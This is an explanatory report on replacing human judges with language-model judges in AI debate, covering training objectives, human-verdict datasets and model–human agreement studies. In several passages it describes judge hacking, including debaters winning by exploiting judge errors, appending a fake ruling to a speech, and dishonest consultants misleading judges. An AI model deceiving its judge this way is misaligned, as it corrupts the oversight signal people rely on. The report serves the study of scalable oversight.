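# Language models as stand-ins for human judges in AI debate

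## Why a model takes the human judge's place in AI debate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer on their own. Two copies of a language model argue over a question in front of a judge, whose verdict determines which copy earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that it would let people train systems more capable than themselves. They intended the judge to be a person. Researchers who have since trained language models to debate have mostly used another language model, a judge model, largely because training takes thousands of verdicts and people cannot supply them fast enough.

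Debaters learn to persuade whichever judge they face, so using a judge model that rules differently from a person changes what they learn.

### One debate, step by step

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

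Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind again. The debaters follow a single line of dispute rather than listing everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches or average temperatures. A debater that changes its answer halfway through, for example to Hawaii, has conceded.

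Training requires the judge's verdict to be a number. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model solve a mathematics problem and another criticise the solution. A judge model ruled on each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards add up to one rather than zero, but this does not change the best strategy.

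### Why a limited judge might be enough

The proposal rests on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, from which its authors hope that honest play will win once both debaters play well. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". On its own, H can settle only easy questions. Add one debater who supplies a statement x, and the system can settle any question whose answer has a proof that H can check:

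∃x H(q, x) = 1

Add an opponent who replies with y, and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

so that Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about n rounds they are disputing a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality, although it could not count all the primes itself.

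The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge, H, can be chosen to suit the problem. A real judge, whether a person or a model, has habits that nobody chose for that purpose. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy and say that experiments must determine whether actual judges are good enough.

### Training by debate and answering by debate

Debate was proposed as a training method. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward for it, and is adjusted to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, but open questions need another source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a sample of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings and then scores the rest. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language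 model grades the outputs. Debate training follows the same pattern, with the verdict on a debate as the reward.

The debaters usually train by self-play, in which the model debates copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for both solver and critic, and trained it in both roles. They did not update the judge while the debaters trained. Irving and colleagues note that after training, a deployed system need only state its answer, without debating first. They expect the benefit to come from the habits the model has acquired.

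Finished models can also debate to settle a single question, without any training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this use of debate for labelling answers right or wrong. They distinguish it from "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote, with no judge to convince. When a debate serves only to answer one question, one verdict may be enough and a person can give it. A mistaken verdict then leads to one wrong answer. In training, a mistaken verdict rewards the behaviour that produced it, and if the judge makes the same mistake regularly, the debaters can come to rely on it.

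Researchers test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had their consultant defend the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, so the judge could not do well simply by agreeing.

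These experiments also need a weak judge, one less capable or less informed than the debaters, because debate is meant for a future in which people oversee systems that outperform them. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge debaters of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

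Arnesen and colleagues created an information gap instead. Their debaters could read a short story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted from it. The question in one debate was why a family is travelling through space. One debater quoted a character's plans for a large community as evidence of a mission to colonise planets, and the other quoted the grandfather on his hundred million dollars as evidence that they wanted money. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable overall than the debaters, which were copies of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. Its only disadvantage was that it hadn't read the full story. The 2018 proposal had suggested this kind of experiment, in which debaters who know more than the judge stand in for debaters who think better. Arnesen and colleagues caution that a gap in information may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning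 ability.

### How many verdicts training takes

The training run of Arnesen and colleagues was small by the standards of the field, which makes it a useful example for counting the judgments that training requires. Their method has the model write two versions of a speech for the same side of a question, then trains it towards the version that leaves the judge more confident in that side. To collect these pairs, they had one debater write two speeches on each of its two turns. Each speech began a separate branch of the debate, so one round produced four finished debates, and the judge had to rule on all four. A second-turn speech took its score from the one debate in which it appeared, and a first-turn speech took the average of its two debates.

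Each training iteration used 1,252 questions, with two rounds per question and four debates per round, for a total of 10,016 verdicts. The researchers ran two iterations, so training the debaters took roughly 20,000 verdicts. Training the consultants used for comparison required additional verdicts. If a person took five minutes to read and judge a debate, a figure assumed here only for scale, a single iteration would take about 835 hours, or 21 working weeks.

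Human studies of debate collect far fewer decisions than training requires. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by human judges across five experiments, with each participant seeing a single debate, and more than 75,000 decisions by model judges. The study did not involve training. One training iteration of the 2024 experiment would have needed about twenty times as many human decisions as the study collected.

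Hiring more people would solve only part of this. The debates of the second iteration did not exist until the first had changed the debaters, so human judges would have had to deliver 10,000 verdicts, wait, and then start again on new debates. Elasky and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which is to collect human labels before training. Those labels describe the output of an older version of the model, and they fit the current one less and less well as training goes on. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight rulings on every exchange because a single ruling by their judge was a noisy signal, and they could hardly have done this with human judges.

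### What the 2018 proposal says about replacing the person

Irving and colleagues anticipated the shortage of human time. In a short passage, they suggest training a model to predict how people would reward the debaters and letting it judge most of the debates. Such a model is a human-verdict judge. They add that if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, the predictor can be less capable than the debaters and should need less training data. To check the predictor, they suggest showing the same debate to it and to a person and comparing the results.

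The paper returns to this point later, where it says that debate might lose out to training methods that need no human input, and that models of human judges would narrow the gap, though perhaps not enough. Neither passage works out what happens when debaters train for a long time against the judge model's mistakes. The paper does mention the general problem elsewhere, noting that reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions.

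Their own experiment used no human verdicts. Language models of the time were too weak to argue, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so the debaters used pixels instead. Both saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels, using the correct labels rather than human judgments.

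This network identified the correct digit 59.4 percent of the time when given six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 percent of images, or on 74.4 percent if the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. The debaters planned each move by playing out 10,000 possible continuations and having the network score each one. Because a six-pixel game took about 60,000 judgments, even this toy version of debate depended on an automatic judge.

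Some researchers who train debaters today assume that developers will fine-tune the judge model until it agrees with human rulings on a small collection of debates, then leave it fixed while the debaters are trained. This is close to the arrangement in the 2018 passage. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments, but Kenton and colleagues prompted a publicly available model with instructions for judging and did not train it on debates.

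### Truth, human judgment and the judge's quirks

A judge model's verdict may track the truth, favoring the debater with the correct answer, or it may track human judgment, favoring the debater people would have chosen. It may also come from a quirk of the model, a response to some feature of the debate that has little to do with who is right and would not have swayed a person.

This report uses "human error" to mean any gap between human judgment and the truth. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Carro and colleagues ran experiments on scientific and technological topics chosen to be unfamiliar. Reading a debate raised the share of people who picked the correct statement from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but more than four in ten were still wrong. A judge model that imitated these people perfectly would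 make the same mistakes.

Imitation error is the difference between how the judge model rules on a debate and how people would rule on it. Quanta Magazine reports several model biases that could cause it, including sensitivity to which debater speaks last and a preference for longer arguments even when they are less persuasive. People have similar biases, so a model's bias counts as imitation error only to the extent that it differs from theirs. Imitation error isn't always harmful, because when most people would choose wrongly, a judge model that disagrees with them may well be right.

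Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The pixel experiment showed a mild case. The network's mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits when the pixels were random, but successful lies clustered once a liar was choosing pixels. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, which meant an honest debater couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

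An answer key reveals mistakes of this kind but not their source. Kenton and colleagues compared their judge's rulings with the known solutions, which shows how often the judge was wrong but not whether people reading the same debates would have been wrong too. Finding that out requires showing people the debates, including some from late in training, when the debaters have had time to learn what their judge will accept.

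## How a judge model is trained, and what it learns to predict

Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to judge debates, or train one on debates labeled with either a person's ruling or the correct answer. The training procedure is the same either way, but the choice of label determines whether the judge learns to predict how a person would rule or which answer is correct.

### The training objective

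Write x for the transcript, including the question and both answers. Let y be 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. The judge model returns p(x), its probability for A, and training adjusts the model to reduce the log loss, averaged over all the labelled debates:

loss = −[ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

The loss is close to 0 when the judge gives the labelled winner a probability close to 1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses.

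Labels on similar transcripts can disagree. Suppose that a share q of the debates that look like x carry the label A. The average loss on those debates is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = q, so the model does best by reporting the share itself. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, meaning that reporting any probability other than the one you believe worsens your expected score.

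When the labels are human verdicts, q is the probability that a person from the same pool of judges would rule for A after reading x. When the labels come from an answer key, q is the probability that A's answer is correct, given the transcript. Actual models only approximate these probabilities, because they learn from a limited number of debates and must generalise to the rest.

### An example in which the two judges disagree

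Some physics puzzles have counterintuitive answers. If debater A defends the false, intuitive answer to a set of these puzzles, and readers side with A 70 percent of the time, a well-trained human-verdict judge outputs 0.70 for A. An answer-key judge that has learned to recognise such puzzles outputs a number close to 0, because A was never right on them in the training data.

The answer-key judge gets this right only if something in the transcript distinguishes the puzzles from ordinary questions. If the puzzles look like ordinary questions, and intuition is correct on three quarters of the questions that look this way, the judge outputs 0.75 for A and gets the puzzles wrong too, even though it was trained on correct labels.

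How researchers use the number also matters. If they use it directly as a reward, the defender of the false answer receives 0.70 and the opponent 0.30. If they turn it into a verdict by picking the likelier side, the human-verdict judge rules for the false answer every time, although individual people did so only 70 percent of the time. The judge is then less accurate on these debates than the people it imitates. On debates where 70 percent of people choose correctly, the same rounding makes the judge always right, much like a majority vote of a large panel.

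Training on people's reported confidence changes the target again. Suppose the 70 percent who choose the false answer, A, are each 60 percent sure of it, while the other 30 percent are each 80 percent sure of the correct answer, B. Average confidence in A is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, so a judge model trained on these confidences narrowly favors B, while one trained on the same people's verdicts favors A.

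### Where the human verdicts come from

Collections of human verdicts on debates are small. One of the main ones comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), for which researchers at New York University recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates on the university's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories and came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. The researchers kept only hard questions, which most people got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but everyone got right with unlimited time.

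One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, of which the judge saw only what the debaters quoted, at most 250 characters each per turn. The judges started out ignorant of the answer, since in 91 percent of debates they began within five points of fifty-fifty.

Judges could question the debaters between rounds. They stated a probability for each answer at every turn and decided when to stop. Their score was

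S = log₂ p* − 0.05t

where p* is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Apart from the charge for length and the base of the logarithm, this is the log loss with its sign reversed. The human judges therefore had the same reason to report honest probabilities as a model trained on log loss.

The researchers told the judges to look for the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and all participants learned that answer after each debate. The verdicts therefore come from people who had received this feedback for months. A judge model trained on them learns to predict practised judges, who may rule differently from someone reading their first debate.

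The team collected 413 rounds, all judged by humans. Judges were right in 84 percent of the 154 debates between people and in 74 percent of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. When GPT-4 argued, accuracy was 78 percent over 87 debates and 80 percent over 76 consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, and GPT-4 was much worse than they were at defending a wrong answer. Because some questions were ambiguous or wrongly marked, the researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 percent.

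They also examined the debates that judges got wrong, and often found more than one cause per debate. In 38 percent, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29 percent, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 25 percent, the judge had stopped after a single round. A judge model trained on human verdicts is trained on all of these rulings as if they were correct. It can learn to reproduce errors that follow a pattern, such as those caused by a false intuition. Random lapses of attention mostly move its probabilities toward 0.5 without changing which side it favours.

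Michael and colleagues also checked whether the judges were calibrated, meaning that a judge who reports 80 percent confidence is right 80 percent of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with a human consultant. In the debates, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time. The judges also varied a good deal in skill, and the two best got all 36 of their debates right. A training set normally pools everyone's rulings, so a model trained on it learns to predict the average judge.

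Michael and colleagues suggested training a judge model on data of this kind, with the correct answers, the human probabilities or some mixture as the target. People can provide labels even for questions whose correct answers nobody knows. Training on correct answers could also teach the model to answer from memory and disregard the debate, because the stories are in the public domain and have probably appeared in the text that large models learn from. Human labels may reduce this problem, since the human judges had no such memory to draw on, but the researchers were unsure whether these labels would fully solve it.

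### Fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues built such a judge the following year. They first considered GPT-4-Turbo with only a prompt. It picked winners fairly well but had two faults.

The judge model was overconfident when asked to state a probability. This is a problem for training because if two speeches for the same side both leave the judge 99 percent sure, both earn the same reward, even if one is better.

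The judge also tended to agree with whoever was talking to it. In consultancy, it sided with the consultant in 72 percent of cases, before the consultant was trained to persuade. Because half of the consultant's answers were wrong, the judge could have been right at most 78 percent of the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalled that the model judge in an earlier experiment had believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Such a judge makes consultancy look worse than it is, and debate look better by comparison.

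The training set contained 851 debates and 760 consultancies that people had judged. These transcripts came from the New York University collection and from experiments that Khan and colleagues published in 2024. Each label recorded which debater the person favoured and how confident they were, from 50 to 100 percent. Arnesen and colleagues estimated that roughly a tenth of the judgments were wrong, and left them in.

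Some labels did not quite match their transcripts. For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues, the model was given only the first round of speeches and trained to predict the ruling a person had made after the third. The researchers justified this by arguing that later rulings should be more accurate, and that extra rounds had made little difference to accuracy in earlier experiments.

The fine-tuned model writes its ruling as a debater's name followed by a percentage. Like any language model, it also assigns a probability to every word it might write next, including each debater's name. Arnesen and colleagues found that the probabilities it gave to the two names were better calibrated than the percentage it wrote. Before fine-tuning, the name probabilities had bunched at 0 and 1, and afterwards they spread out.

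The log loss may explain this. Fine-tuning penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word. When the next word is a name, this penalty is the loss defined above, with the human verdict as y, and it is lowest on average when the model's probability for A equals the share of people who would name A. The percentage that follows is also predicted text, and reading a single percentage discards the other values to which the model gave some probability.

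This judge therefore estimates how likely a person is to rule for A. Arnesen and colleagues used that number as the probability that A was correct, which is safe only where people rule correctly, as they mostly did on these stories. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original on debates and consultancies held back from training.

At an early stage of the project, when each side gave a single speech, fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69 to 74 percent and cut its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, from 0.29 to 0.17. Before fine-tuning, the judge had done worse than if it had always answered "50 percent", which gives a score of 0.25. Crude tricks, such as ending a speech with a line that imitated a ruling in its favour, had raised the untrained judge's error rate by ten percentage points but had no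 effect after fine-tuning. The team also tried using correct answers as labels, but human labels gave better calibration, probably because an answer key contains no degrees of confidence.

Fine-tuning removed the bias towards the consultant and may have overcorrected. The new judge sided with the first version of the researchers' own consultant, built on a small Llama 3 model, only 36 percent of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect the rate was low because all the consultants in the judge's training data were people or GPT-4-Turbo. The small model's speeches may have been weaker or unfamiliar. The judge was never trained on transcripts from the debaters and consultants it later rewarded.

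### Judges trained on correct answers

Answer-key labels take almost no work to produce when researchers choose questions whose answers they already know. The digit classifier that Irving and colleagues used as a judge in 2018 trained on about 3.8 million labelled examples for the six-pixel game (30,000 batches of 128 images), while the GPT-4-Turbo judge trained on 1,611 transcripts. The classifier gave each of the ten digits a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. In a second version of the game, the debaters revealed only four pixels. The classifier recognised 48.2 percent of digits from four random pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2 percent of images when both debaters committed to a digit in advance.

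Bayes' rule shows what can go wrong when a network trained on random pixels has to judge chosen ones:

P(A is right | x) = P(x | A is right) × P(A is right) / P(x)

The term P(x | A is right) is how often this set of pixels turns up when A is telling the truth, and it depends on who picks the pixels. A liar who claims that a 5 is an 8 will reveal the few pixels that suggest an 8, so these turn up far more often than they would by chance. The network still treats them as a random sample, so it gives the lie too high a probability. The honest debater usually won anyway because it was choosing pixels too. Similarly, the probabilities from a judge of written debates hold for debates like those in its training data, whichever labels it trained on, and can become less accurate once the debaters change how they argue.

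Irving and colleagues decided not to continue training the network on the debaters' chosen pixels with the true digits as labels, because this assumes that someone knows the truth during the game.

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023) trained the judge and debaters together, using versions of Claude 2 for all of them. The questions came from QuALITY, with 1,586 for training and 500 held back for testing. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's. A program checked every quotation against the source story, and the judge was told to trust only the quotations that passed. The debaters learned from the judge's verdicts, and the judge learned from the correct answers to a random fraction of the questions.

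Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. Both figures pool speeches by debaters of every strength, so the improvement came from the judge. Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without any speeches. Its accuracy started at 67.2 percent and finished at 67.0, because it memorised its training answers and learned nothing that helped on new questions. The speeches therefore raised accuracy by about six points at the start of training and nearly eleven at the end. But he found no strong sign that the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved.

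Guessing would give 50 percent, so about 17 points of the blind judge's score came from the wording of the questions and answers or from what the model already knew.

A judge trained with an answer key is useful for oversight only if it is also reliable on questions that have no key. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task to see whether its rulings become reliable there too. Researchers would need the new task's answers to score the result, but the judge would not have access to them.

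In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), Charlie George, Justin Reppert and Andreas Stuhlmüller used weaker judges and no hidden text. They took questions on subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and law from the MMLU Pro test and cut the ten answer options to two. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini as judges, each on 500 debates labelled with the correct answer, and tested them on 1,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The last column covers debates in which the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and another copy of GPT-4o picked the best.

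| Judge | No debate (blind judge) | Debaters of the judge's own class | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20 | 69.75 | 73.15 | 75.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.00 | 77.65 | 79.25 | 79.75 |

Debate between stronger models added at most about six points for both judges. Fine-tuning was essential to this gain. Without it, a GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind judge, whichever models were debating.

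But the benefit of fine-tuning disappeared when the team trained judges on debates by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The team presumes that these judges learned to ignore the debates. This can happen because the log loss depends only on how well the judge predicts the label. If many of the training speeches are poor guides to the answer, a judge may do nearly as well from the question alone. Such a judge could be fairly accurate but useless for training debaters, because their reward would not depend on what they wrote.

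The team also reported that judge accuracy rose with the skill of the debaters. A reader pointed out that the judge had trained on debates by GPT-4o, so debates by weaker models were also less familiar to it, and unfamiliarity alone might have lowered its accuracy. The team replied that the debaters' skill ratings stayed about the same under an untrained judge, and that giving each debater a judge trained on its own debates would produce roughly the same curve of accuracy against skill. The stable ratings support the skill measurements but don't answer the objection about accuracy. The claim about separately trained judges would answer it, but the team gave no figures for that claim.

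### Judge models in 2025 and 2026

Several debate studies have since collected new human verdicts and used model judges alongside them, but they prompted the models instead of training them on the verdicts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited human judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs and gave its model judges personas designed to mirror them. Carro and colleagues also gave their model judges prior beliefs in the prompt. Giving a model a persona does not train it to match the rate at which people with those beliefs rule each way, so any resemblance has to be checked afterwards.

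The human results from the 2025 study also show that the choice of transcripts matters when people supply the labels. Reading a debate improved people's Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, while reading a consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. A judge model trained on the consultancy rulings would learn from people whom the consultant had made more confident and less reliable.

Models that grade ordinary chatbot answers are commonly trained on human preferences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared six such judges with the models they were built from and found that fine-tuning had made most of the judges more robust. It also gives examples of human biases in the training data, which fine-tuning can pass on to the judge.

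Poor calibration was one of the two reasons for fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo, but it may be less of a problem with current models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. The calibration error was 0.056 for the confidence that Claude Haiku states in words, 0.075 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 0.087 for Claude Opus. Jev 1.14, a specialised model that gives its decision in a single step, had the lowest error, at 0.019. None of the answers in these tests came from a debater trained against the judge, so calibration errors may be higher in debate training.

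## How closely model judges match human judges

Researchers have given model and human judges the same material and compared how often they were right, how they ranked a set of speeches, or how much their judgments shifted when a debater's rhetoric changed. A model can match people on one of these measures and differ from them on another.

Accuracy is the easiest to compare and the least informative about agreement. Suppose two judges rule on the same two-answer debates, one correctly on a share a of them and the other on a share b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of debates on which they agree lies between

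|a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|

Two judges who are each right half the time could agree on every debate or on none. If one is right 58 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, they agree on between 48 and 68 percent of debates, so the second judge is a poor imitation of the first despite being more accurate.

### Before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues asked people and eight language models to choose between two statements, read a debate about them, and choose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

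The table covers the 92 people who judged alone and the five larger models, which had no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns are counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
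| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Of these models, only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant change in accuracy. Three other models, all small and open, were less accurate after reading the debates. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4 to 62.8 percent, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2 to 58.6, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5, although only Gemma's fall was significant.

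The study's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not. The starting points make that comparison difficult. People began below chance, while the larger models began at around 85 percent or higher, probably because the facts were in their training data. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the debate, c the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and l the share of right answers that the judge abandons. The change in accuracy is

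(1 − a)c − a·l

A judge that starts at 85 percent accuracy has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so its accuracy rises only if the share of wrong answers it corrects (c) is more than 5.7 times the share of right answers it abandons (l). People corrected 35 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 11 percent of their right ones. If they had started at 85 percent and switched at those same rates, the debates would have lowered their accuracy by nearly four points.

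The larger models look more like people by these rates than by the headline figures. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at the same rate as people but corrected only 18 percent of its wrong ones. These rates are based on small numbers, since a model that was right 93 percent of the time made only 14 mistakes. The models' mistakes may also differ from people's. A person who has never heard of a subject is guessing, and a good argument may easily change the guess, whereas a well-informed model probably gets only the harder or more misleading questions wrong.

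The human gain may also be somewhat overstated, because the 92 solo judges started out unusually inaccurate. The other groups of people in the study started close to 50 percent. Two of those groups read the same kind of debate and answered individually before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, compared with 16.3 for the solo judges, and neither group's gain was significant after correction for multiple tests.

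People and models also responded differently to a consultant. Human accuracy hardly changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, and its confidence fell slightly. A developer who used Claude to predict how a consultant would affect people's confidence would therefore have wrongly expected it to fall.

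### Writing false beliefs into the prompt

Carro and colleagues gave the models general beliefs in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before its task, so that they would start out more like the human participants. The belief was true half the time (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist) and false the other half. The researchers had sorted the human participants by which of these beliefs they already held.

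The prompts brought average accuracy down to roughly the human level. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.3 percent before the debates to 50.8 after them, GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1. But these averages combine verdicts made under true and false beliefs, and accuracy differed greatly between the two. After the debate, Claude was right 93 percent of the time when its prompt contained the true belief and 8 percent of the time when it contained the false one, compared with 70 and 44 percent for people. Claude's average accuracy was therefore within seven points of the human average, but its accuracy in each group was far from that of people.

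Part of the difference existed before any debate. People's answers to the specific question fitted their general belief 67 percent of the time, while the answers of models prompted to hold a belief fitted it 87 percent of the time. A person can believe that supersonic airliners never existed and still guess correctly about a particular American law.

The debates helped people with a false general belief, who improved from 20 to 44 percent, but hurt some of the models. Among models given a false belief, Claude fell from 13 to 8 percent and GPT-5.2 from 17 to 6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent and GPT-4o from 18 to 27. Gemini 3 Flash gained less than two points. The choice of model can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether a misinformed judge learns from debate.

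These results are hard to interpret because the prompt gave the model conflicting instructions. It told the model to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been unpersuaded, or it may have been playing its assigned role. Carro and colleagues accept that this conflict could explain some of the mixed results.

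The researchers also tried to give the three small models beliefs in other ways, including assigning them personas with demographic details and directly changing their internal activations. Debate produced no significant improvement with any of these methods. When the researchers combined all the methods to give Qwen a false belief, its accuracy fell from 31 percent before the debates to 4 percent after them, and it became more confident.

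Rahman and colleagues had used a similar method a year earlier in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, with claims about COVID-19 and climate change. As Carro and colleagues recount, the model judges whose personas mirrored the human judges' beliefs were more accurate than both the human judges and the models without personas. This counts against the personas as a substitute for human judges, because if a model is right more often than the people it represents, its verdicts must differ from theirs in some debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models had learned in training.

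### Rating debate speeches

Human ratings are the standard when a question has no correct answer. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 speeches about topics such as whether to ban anonymous posts. The speeches came from an earlier evaluation of Project Debater, an IBM system built to debate people. Experts had delivered 152 of them, and automated systems had produced the rest, some by combining arguments written by people. Fifteen annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side, and the models were given the same task. No opponent responded to the speeches, so the study covers only part of what a debate judge does.

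The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The first, kappa, compares the scores of two raters and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each score. The correction matters whenever raters favour some answers. Two judges who each pick the first speaker in 80 percent of debates would agree 68 percent of the time even if their choices were unrelated. If they agree 84 percent of the time, kappa is 0.5. The study used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two scores are close. To test whether a model could stand in for a person, the researchers took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one of each pair with the model, and recalculated kappa. Some models agreed with the remaining annotator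 as well as the replaced one had, and Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better.

The second measure, Kendall's tau, measures how closely the model's ranking of the speeches matches their ranking by average human rating, regardless of the exact scores. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did poorly on it. Larger ones generally did well, with some exceptions, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Asking the larger models to explain their scores usually improved their results a little.

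The two measures sometimes gave different results for which model was closer to human judges. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. The smaller model's scores were distributed more like human scores, but the larger model better identified which speeches people preferred.

In general, the strong models ranked speeches much as people did but scored them lower, though the gap varied. Qwen2.5-72B gave the expert speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but gave those written by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Strong model judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the experts, so a dislike of machine-written text would not explain the low scores. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that stronger judges are more decisive and exaggerate the difference between good and bad work. They add that averaging fifteen people's ratings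 smooths out extremes, which could make human ratings look milder than any single rater's.

How much this matters for a debate judge depends on how the verdict becomes a reward. If the judge only names a winner, a model that ranks the two sides as people would gives the same result, however harsh its scores. But Arnesen and colleagues rewarded debaters according to the judge's confidence. With that kind of reward, a judge that exaggerates differences would reward a slightly better speech much more than people would, even when both favoured the same side.

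### Rhetoric that sways both

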